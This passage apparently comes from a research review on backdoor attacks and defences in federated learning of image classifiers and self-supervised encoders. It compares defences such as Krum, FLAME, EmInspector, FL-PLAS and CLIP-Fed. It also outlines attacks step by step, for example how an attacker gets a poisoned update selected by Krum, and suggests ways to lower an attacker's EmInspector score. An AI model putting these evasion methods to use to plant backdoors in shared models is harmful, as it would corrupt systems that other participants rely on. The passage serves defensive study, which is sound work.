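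FoolsGold and AlignIns blocked backdoors on even data but let them through on uneven data. FLAME blocked them on both, but it lost almost 7 points of accuracy on uneven data. In nearly every uneven test, whatever the dataset, it wrongly excluded about 32% of the honest clients (5 of 16), leaving about 11 of the 20 clients. Another defence, Snowball, excluded 88% of the honest clients, and its average accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 fell to 54.9%.

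FedSurrogate tries to reduce such false alarms. In each round, it clusters clients using only the five layers in which their updates differ most in direction. It then uses each client's record over past rounds to readmit honest clients that the clustering excluded and remove attackers that it missed. The published scoring rule seems to have a sign error, because honest clients are supposed to score high but the rule readmits those with low scores. For clients that remain under suspicion, the server replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a lower weight. On CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among clients, FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of honest clients.

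In a mixed federation, client updates might differ most in certain layers simply because the losses conflict there. FedSurrogate could then flag the clients with the less common objective and overwrite the layers that their training had changed most.

The comparison favours the defences in one respect, because malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round while honest clients made two, and Ye and colleagues found that extra passes make attackers easier to detect. The two studies' results for FLShield also differ. It worked in most of the uneven settings that Ye and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. In the tests by Abacha and colleagues, the full trigger had an ASR of 99.7% against FLShield on uneven data and 97.0% on even data. Since FLShield failed there even when clients agreed, differences in set-up or implementation probably matter as much as uneven data.

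### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker that knows the server's rule can design its update to pass. In an early test of norm clipping, Sun and colleagues used an attacker that knew the threshold and trained its model to stay within it. The federation had handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round included 30 clients, one of them always malicious, and the attacker tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a threshold of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little noise.

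In most rounds 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server could set a threshold that affected the attacker more than honest clients. That may not be possible in a mixed federation. If contrastive updates are typically four times as long as supervised ones, a threshold that suits the supervised clients will cut the contrastive clients' influence to a quarter, but one that suits the contrastive clients will let an attacker with labels send an update four times as long as an honest supervised client's. Separate thresholds would avoid this if the server knows which objective each client uses.

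*Bypassing Krum*, whose results on uneven data appeared earlier, shows how an attacker can get selected without seeing any honest updates. *Bypassing Krum* describes these steps:

1. The attacker trains six clean models on parts of its own data, with different learning rates and numbers of passes, to imitate honest clients.
2. It trains a backdoored model in the usual way.
3. It continues training with extra loss terms that pull the update towards its nearest clean models and towards a typical length.
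4. If the update is still too far from the best-placed clean model, the attacker moves it closer, but keeps at least a quarter of the original difference.

The test used CIFAR-10 and three malicious clients among the ten in each round, a number that Krum should tolerate. Under Krum, a simple scaled backdoor had a final ASR of 7.9%, while the adapted attack reached 100% and left clean accuracy at 91.8%. Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds, compared with 9 for an older attack, and this was enough for the adapted attack to succeed. With only one malicious client per round, the ASR was still 98.2%. The attack also reached 97.7% under trimmed mean, which it was not designed to beat.

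This method might be easier to use in a mixed federation than it first appears. Since Krum favours the larger group, the attacker would only need clean models trained for that group's objective and wouldn't have to imitate every kind of honest client.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker even more information, letting it see all honest updates before sending its own and know every detail of the server's rule. Against Krum, the attacker starts from a backdoored update and moves it towards the honest average just until Krum would select it. Against norm clipping, it scales its update to exactly the permitted length. Against FLAME, it adds loss terms that align its update with the accepted cluster and keep it from becoming too short.

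With 20 clients and evenly split CIFAR-10 data, one malicious client was enough to break Krum, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.3%, and norm clipping, with 90.5%. Two malicious clients barely broke FLAME, with an ASR of 55.6%, and eight raised the ASR to 98.3%. These results describe a worst case because the attacker saw honest updates in advance, which real attackers rarely do. But the attack in *Bypassing Krum* defeated Krum without that information.

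Uneven data did not consistently help or hurt this attacker. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker needed four malicious clients instead of two to break FLAME, but two instead of four to break Multi-Metrics, which ranks updates by three measures of distance and averages the best 30%. One malicious client was still enough to break Krum.

### Combining filters with fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters such as Krum catch updates that lie far away, but they have to accept some that lie close. Fine-tuning the shared model on clean data can remove a backdoor planted by small deviations, but it can't remove a strong one without damaging the model. An attacker can therefore beat a filter with small deviations and fine-tuning with large ones. Two filters share the same weakness, as do two ways of cleaning the model, so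 Fenaux and colleagues argue that a server should combine one of each.

The experiments paired several filters with a fine-tuning method that uses high learning rates and limits the size of each gradient. The server needed 2,000 labelled images, 4% of the total training data. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent for the three best combinations when eight of the 20 clients were malicious.

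| Filter, with fine-tuning | ASR, even data | Accuracy, even data | ASR, uneven data | Accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 13.7 | 74.9 | 12.6 | 70.1 |
| Krum | 26.9 | 76.0 | 19.9 | 73.3 |
| Multi-Metrics | 35.5 | 79.6 | 37.9 | 74.3 |

Fenaux and colleagues describe all three as undefeated, but they treat an ASR below 50% as a successful defence. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of triggered images still received the attacker's label. The defences also reduced accuracy considerably. FLAME without fine-tuning had an accuracy of 80.1% on even data under the same number of attackers, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model. Pairing norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients.

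The attacks were optimised against the filter alone, not against the filter combined with fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the best attack on the filter gets the largest possible deviation past it, which is also what an attacker needs to survive fine-tuning. Their argument holds only if surviving fine-tuning depends on the size of the deviation. An attacker might instead find a small change that fine-tuning leaves alone, such as one in weights that clean data rarely affect.

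Differences in client objectives would probably widen the gap between defences that filter updates and those that fine-tune the model. If honest updates lie far apart, a filter has to accept larger deviations, which leaves stronger backdoors for fine-tuning to remove. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy would also require a labelled dataset and a classification head on the server, and would pull the encoder away from what the self-supervised clients had trained it to do.

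### Why FedGrad needs a shared head

Some defences examine only the classifier's last layer, because it reveals which labels a client trained on. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on this property. For an image with features $h$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights for class $c$ is $(p_c - 1)\,h$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c\,h$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$.

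The row for the correct class therefore moves in the opposite direction from all the others. Suppose the features are (1, 2), the predicted probabilities for three classes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the first class is correct. Adding up the gradients in each row then gives −2.4, 0.9 and 1.5. Over a whole round, these sums roughly reflect the client's labels.

In early rounds, FedGrad looks for clients whose updates are unusually similar, because attackers who relabel many images as the same target class send similar updates, while honest clients with uneven data don't. As honest models become more alike in later rounds, FedGrad adds a second filter. It also tracks how clients relate to each other across rounds, so that one unusual round isn't enough to classify an honest client as an attacker.

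All of this requires every client to send a head whose rows stand for the same classes. The outputs of a SimCLR client's projection head don't correspond to classes, so there is no row for "bird" to compare. If clients keep their classification heads private, the server doesn't receive the rows. If only some clients send a classification head, FedGrad could check only those clients, and an attacker could avoid the check by claiming to have no labels and sending a poisoned encoder.

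Defences that compare clients' last layers can also miss a backdoor when every client sends that layer. In tests by Abacha and colleagues on CIFAR-10, FedGrad kept the success rate of the full-trigger attack below 1%, but Neurotoxin reached 99.9% whether the data was split evenly or unevenly across clients. On the uneven split, FedGrad flagged 98% of the honest clients and only 1% of the malicious ones.

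## Do defences that inspect features or change the training objective work better?

A defence in which the server compares clients' features stopped a backdoor that seven other defences missed, but later attacks evaded it. Training the encoder without labels can weaken attacks that only mislabel images, but it gives little protection against an attacker who controls a client's training, because that attacker can also plant a backdoor without labels.

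In every test below, the honest clients all trained on the same kind of objective, either self-supervised or supervised.

### How EmInspector scores clients

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed *EmInspector*, a defence for self-supervised federations. The server feeds the same few images to every encoder it receives, compares the resulting features, and discards clients that resemble the rest too closely. Most other defences discard clients that differ from the rest.

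If $f_i(x)$ is the feature vector that client $i$'s encoder produces for image $x$, the client's total similarity to the others is

$$d_i(x) = \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big)$$

where $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The server then scores the clients as follows:

1. For each inspection image, it computes $d_i(x)$ for every client.
2. It sets a threshold at the mean or the median of these totals, whichever is higher.
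3. It adds 1 to a client's score if the client's total reaches the threshold and subtracts 1 if not.
4. After the last image, it removes every client with a positive score and averages the rest.

The server needs neither labels for the inspection images nor knowledge of the trigger. The method relies on a side effect of the attack. The attacker trains the encoder to give triggered images the features of the target class, but those images also contain ordinary content. Qian and colleagues argue that the encoder partly learns from that content, so the features of clean images also drift towards the target class.

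Suppose two backdoored encoders give the target class the same features. If both encoders' features for an inspection image have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target's, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. If the attack raises the similarity to the target to 0.95, that minimum rises to 0.81. Honest encoders have no common target, and random crops and colour changes scatter their features further.

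### The attack it was built against

The malicious clients minimise nearly the same loss as in BAGEL, with a reference image for the target class and a clean encoder to imitate. They train honestly for the first of ten local passes to make detection harder. Either they all use the same trigger or each uses a piece of it.

The federation had 25 clients training with SimCLR, and ten took part in each round. Each client had images from only two classes of CIFAR-10 or four of CIFAR-100, while STL-10 was split randomly. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent when 20% of clients were malicious and used the same trigger. FLARE is an earlier defence that removes clients whose features are outliers.

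| Server rule | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 13.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 96.9 | 99.5 | 75.3 |
| Krum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 99.4 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| FLARE | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| EmInspector | 17.7 | 8.8 | 0.2 |

EmInspector brought the attack success rate close to its level without an attack and changed clean accuracy by less than two points. Krum and FLARE did worse than plain averaging on CIFAR-100, probably because they kept the malicious models and discarded honest ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the attackers in the plain-averaging test seem to have skipped the honest first pass.

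The attack needed several malicious clients. With 10% of clients malicious, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 56.5% when they all used the same trigger and 16.6% when they split one between them, which is barely above the level without an attack. Splitting the trigger lowered ASR in all twelve comparisons with equal numbers of attackers. Lian and colleagues' finding that adding attackers matters more than splitting the trigger seems to hold for self-supervised training too.

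EmInspector flagged every malicious client in these tests, but it also flagged honest ones. With 20% of clients malicious, it wrongly removed 5% of honest clients. With 10% malicious it removed 20%, and with no attackers it removed 35%. This happens because the threshold is an average, and some clients always lie above it. If the server knows roughly how many attackers to expect, it can raise the threshold, which cut wrongful removals from 20% to zero in the test with 10% malicious clients. Removing a third of the honest clients lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, but the loss could be larger if those clients held data that nobody else had.

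Ten inspection images were enough for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 were enough for STL-10. Photographs of traffic signs also worked for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, so the server can use public images. The server needs access to each client's encoder separately, which rules out protocols that reveal only the sum of the updates.

### Later attacks against EmInspector

Three of the attacks described earlier were tested against EmInspector. The table compares them with the attack in Qian and colleagues' own test.

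| Attack | Malicious clients | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, same trigger | 5 of 25 | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| ADCA | 5 of 25 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HPE | 1 of 5 | 94.4 | 92.2 |
| IPBA | 1 of 5 | 95.5 | 98.3 |

EmInspector still did better than any other defence against ADCA. Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 90 to 93% on the same two datasets under FLAME, FLTrust and two defences designed for self-supervised training.

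EmInspector barely helped against HPE and IPBA. HPE's ASR was only 1 to 2 points lower under EmInspector than under Krum or FLAME, and IPBA's ASR was higher under EmInspector in three of four comparisons. One possible reason is that each of these tests had a single attacker, so there was no second backdoored encoder for the attacker's encoder to resemble. This can't be the whole explanation, because EmInspector detected every attacker in the original test with 10% malicious clients, where an average round included only about one. HPE also keeps the ordinary contrastive loss in its objective, which may scatter its features like those of an honest client.

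The IPBA and HPE papers report the final ASR but not how often EmInspector flagged the attacker. They also don't test EmInspector against the original attack in their five-client federation. Without that control, we can't tell whether the new attacks are harder to detect or EmInspector works poorly with so few clients. The same research group wrote all three attack papers, so an independent test would help.

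Qian and colleagues tested attackers that knew about the defence, giving each one a different reference image or a different clean encoder to imitate, but ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed below 16%. None of these attackers trained directly to lower its own score. To do that, an attacker could estimate the honest features by training clean copies of the encoder, then add a loss term that keeps its own features slightly further from their average.

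Attackers could also aim at different classes, which would pull clean images in different directions and should make the attackers' encoders resemble each other less. In BAGEL, each malicious client can target a separate task. Huang and colleagues found this version harder to defend against than one in which every attacker targets all the tasks, but neither of their two defences was EmInspector.

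A server can also inspect the finished encoder. DECREE tries to reconstruct a trigger from the encoder and flags the encoder if the trigger is small enough to score below 0.1. IPBA's encoders scored between 0.19 and 0.37, so it missed them. Neural Cleanse does something similar for classifiers and flags scores above 2, but classifiers built on IPBA's encoders scored at most 1.37. A search for a small patch may miss IPBA's trigger, which is a faint change to the image rather than a patch. But HPE evaded both methods with a patch, so the kind of trigger doesn't fully explain these failures.

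### Would honest clients form clusters of their own?

EmInspector can score any client that sends an encoder, with or without a head, but its main tests used only self-supervised clients. In a mixed federation, honest encoders might form two clusters, and the scoring rule would then treat the larger one as suspicious.

Suppose a round includes six honest self-supervised clients, three honest clients with labels and one attacker that imitates the labelled ones. For a given image, two honest clients have a similarity of 0.8 if they share an objective. Clients in different groups have a similarity of 0.2, and the attacker has a similarity of 0.9 to each labelled client. The totals are:

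- 4.8 for each self-supervised client
- 3.7 for each honest client with labels
- 3.9 for the attacker

The mean is 4.38 and the median is 4.8, so the threshold is 4.8. The server flags all six self-supervised clients and keeps the attacker, whose share of the average rises from 10% to 25%. Real totals would vary within each group, so the server would flag about five clients per image instead of six, all of them self-supervised. An attacker could therefore avoid being flagged by joining the smaller group.

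In this example, if the server scored each group separately, it would flag only the attacker among the four clients with labels. The attacker's total would be 2.7, above the threshold of 2.55, while the honest clients' totals would be 2.5. The self-supervised group would still lose honest members, as in the test without attackers. The server would also have to know each client's true objective.

It is unclear whether the features separate this much, because all clients start each round from the same encoder, which limits how far their features can diverge. Before using EmInspector, a server could check for separate clusters by comparing the average similarity within the two groups to the average similarity between them.

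### Learning the encoder without labels

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) changed how the model learns instead of looking for attackers. They argue that end-to-end supervised training clusters triggered images in feature space. These images show different objects but have the same label, so cross-entropy pushes their features together.

Their method, decoupled training, has three stages:

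1. Train the encoder by self-supervision, ignoring all labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the head on the labelled images.
3. Discard the labels that the resulting model finds least credible, and fine-tune the whole model on the remaining labels and the unlabelled images.

For example, an attacker might add a trigger to a photo of a truck and label it "bird". The first stage trains the encoder without labels, so the encoder will probably give the photo features similar to those of other trucks. The second stage trains the head on many photos that have similar features and the label "truck", and on one labelled "bird". The false label then acts like an ordinary labelling mistake and has little effect on the head.

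This defence assumes an attacker who can alter the training data but not the training itself. A single trusted party trains the model and carries out all three stages. In a federation, each client trains its own copy, so a malicious client can skip the first stage or replace its loss.

*FLPurifier* (2024) brings the idea to federated learning, using contrastive training to remove backdoors. In a paper on their own defence, CLIP-Fed, Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that FLPurifier breaks the link between the trigger and the target label during training, but object that this adds to the clients' computing work. Jiale Zhang, Chengcheng Zhu and Xiaobing Sun, the first three authors of *FLPurifier*, are also the first three authors of *BADFSS*, a 2024 paper that plants backdoors in federations that use contrastive training.

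The two findings are compatible if they concern different attackers:

- **An attacker who only mislabels images** loses most of its influence over the encoder, because self-supervised training ignores labels. It could still affect a head that the clients share.
- **An attacker who adds triggers to images of the target class** doesn't need false labels. Qian and colleagues found that poisoning data in this way had little effect in a self-supervised federation. But in HPE's tests with one malicious client out of five, two such attacks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, each reached an ASR of about 52% with an STL-10 encoder and a CIFAR-10 classifier.
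- **An attacker who controls its client's training** can directly give triggered images the features of the target class, as in BAGEL, BADFSS, IPBA, HPE and ADCA.

Decoupled training would also give all honest clients in a mixed federation the same encoder objective, if clients with labels trained the encoder by self-supervision and used their labels only for the head. Defences that compare updates would then only have to handle differences between honest clients caused by uneven data. However, the labels would no longer improve the encoder, and they are the main thing that labelled clients add.

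In model-contrastive federated learning, clients train a classifier with both a cross-entropy loss and a contrastive loss that compares features from the local and shared models. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence for this setup.

### FL-PLAS: sharing only some layers

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defends against backdoors by keeping each client's head private, so the server never spreads a head that links the trigger to the target label. The defence needs no data on the server and doesn't rely on most clients being honest.

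The design is based on a test that swapped the encoders and heads of two digit classifiers, one clean and one backdoored. The backdoored head gave every triggered image the target label, even with the clean encoder, while the clean head did so for only 10% of them with either encoder. A clean encoder evidently passes on enough information about the trigger for a poisoned head to respond to it.

In the main tests, all 100 clients trained with labels on uneven data, and 30 took part in each round. The table shows results, in per cent, when 90% of clients were malicious. The FL-PLAS results are averages over the honest clients' own models. The defence FLTrust compares clients' updates with one computed from clean data on the server, here 100 examples.

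| Test | ASR, plain average | ASR, FLTrust | ASR, FL-PLAS | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy, FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 35 | 11 | 5 | 65 | 76 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 49 | 1 | 1 | 34 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 46 | 1 | 0.4 | 76 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, rare aircraft images | 84 | 85 | 47 | 69 | 75 |

FL-PLAS did well against patches and green cars, but the ASR on rare aircraft images was still 47%. Few defences work at all when 90% of clients are malicious. However, every attack in these tests relabelled images, and Zhang and colleagues leave model poisoning for future work. BapFL has already shown that an attacker can get past private heads by training the encoder against many possible heads.

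Keeping only the final layer private was not enough even against relabelling. In a CIFAR-10 test with a 13-layer network and 90% malicious clients, sharing 12 layers gave an attack success rate of 36.9%, about the same as plain averaging in the main test. Sharing 11 layers lowered it to 10.9% and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points. The head may have seemed so important in the swapping test because it contained two of the digit classifier's four layers.

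Clients that have no head can take part in FL-PLAS by sending the lower layers of their encoder, but the upper layers would stay private, so the federation would lose part of what those clients learned. An unlabelled client would also need labelled data to train its own head. Downloading one from another client instead would bring back the risk that FL-PLAS is designed to remove.

### CLIP-Fed: repairing the shared model

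Gai and colleagues' method, CLIP-Fed, lets some malicious updates through and then repairs the shared model. The method uses CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. The clients all train classifiers on labelled data.

The server first builds its own dataset without any client images. A multimodal language model turns class names into descriptions, such as a frog partly hidden by leaves, and the server generates labelled images from these descriptions. The server also adds noise to the image frequencies that visible triggers change most, so that the repair covers images that resemble triggered ones.

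In each round the server then does the following:

1. It compresses the clients' weights into fewer dimensions and groups them with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses. It averages only a cluster with at least half of the clients.
2. It retrains the averaged encoder so that the features $v$ of an image of class $c$ move towards CLIP's features for that class and away from other classes.
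3. It trains the whole classifier to predict the correct labels and match CLIP's predictions.

For the second step, the server minimises losses of the form

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq c} \exp(\text{sim}(v, e_k)/\tau)}$$

where $e_c$ is CLIP's feature vector for the image or for the name of its class, and the vectors $e_k$ represent the other classes. The third step uses

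$$\ell_{\text{CE}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{CLIP}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's class probabilities are from CLIP's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that term. CLIP therefore plays no part in grouping the clients, only in the repair.

Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed, which repairs the model after averaging, with 100 clients whose data was uneven. For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.1% under plain averaging, 3.6% under FLAME and 2.8% under CLIP-Fed. The gap between the two defences was larger on CIFAR-100, where ASR was 38.0% under FLAME and 0.4% under CLIP-Fed. On a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, CLIP-Fed held ASR to 4.9% when 40% of clients were malicious. Across three levels of unevenness on CIFAR-10, its ASR was between 0.9% and 2.8%, which fits the argument that repair after averaging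 depends less on agreement among clients.

Both repair steps helped against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Leaving out the second step raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.3%, and leaving out the third raised it to 7.4%. Plots of the feature space also support the premise behind decoupled training. Nearly all triggered images formed a separate cluster without a defence, but grouped with their true classes after the repair.

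CLIP-Fed also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.9% to 81.5%. The gain probably comes from CLIP's pretraining and the extra labelled images, which plain averaging and FLAME didn't have. The tests therefore don't show how much of the benefit would remain on a task that CLIP handles badly, such as reading specialised medical scans. The defence also depends on CLIP having no backdoor of its own. All four attacks targeted supervised classifiers, and none was adapted to get around the repair.

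Only part of CLIP-Fed would work for clients without a head. The server could group encoders by their weights, but it might find no majority cluster if the two objectives produce different weights. The second step could repair an encoder without a head, but it pulls images of the same class together, which could undo some of what contrastive clients learn by pushing those images apart. The third step wouldn't work because it needs class predictions.
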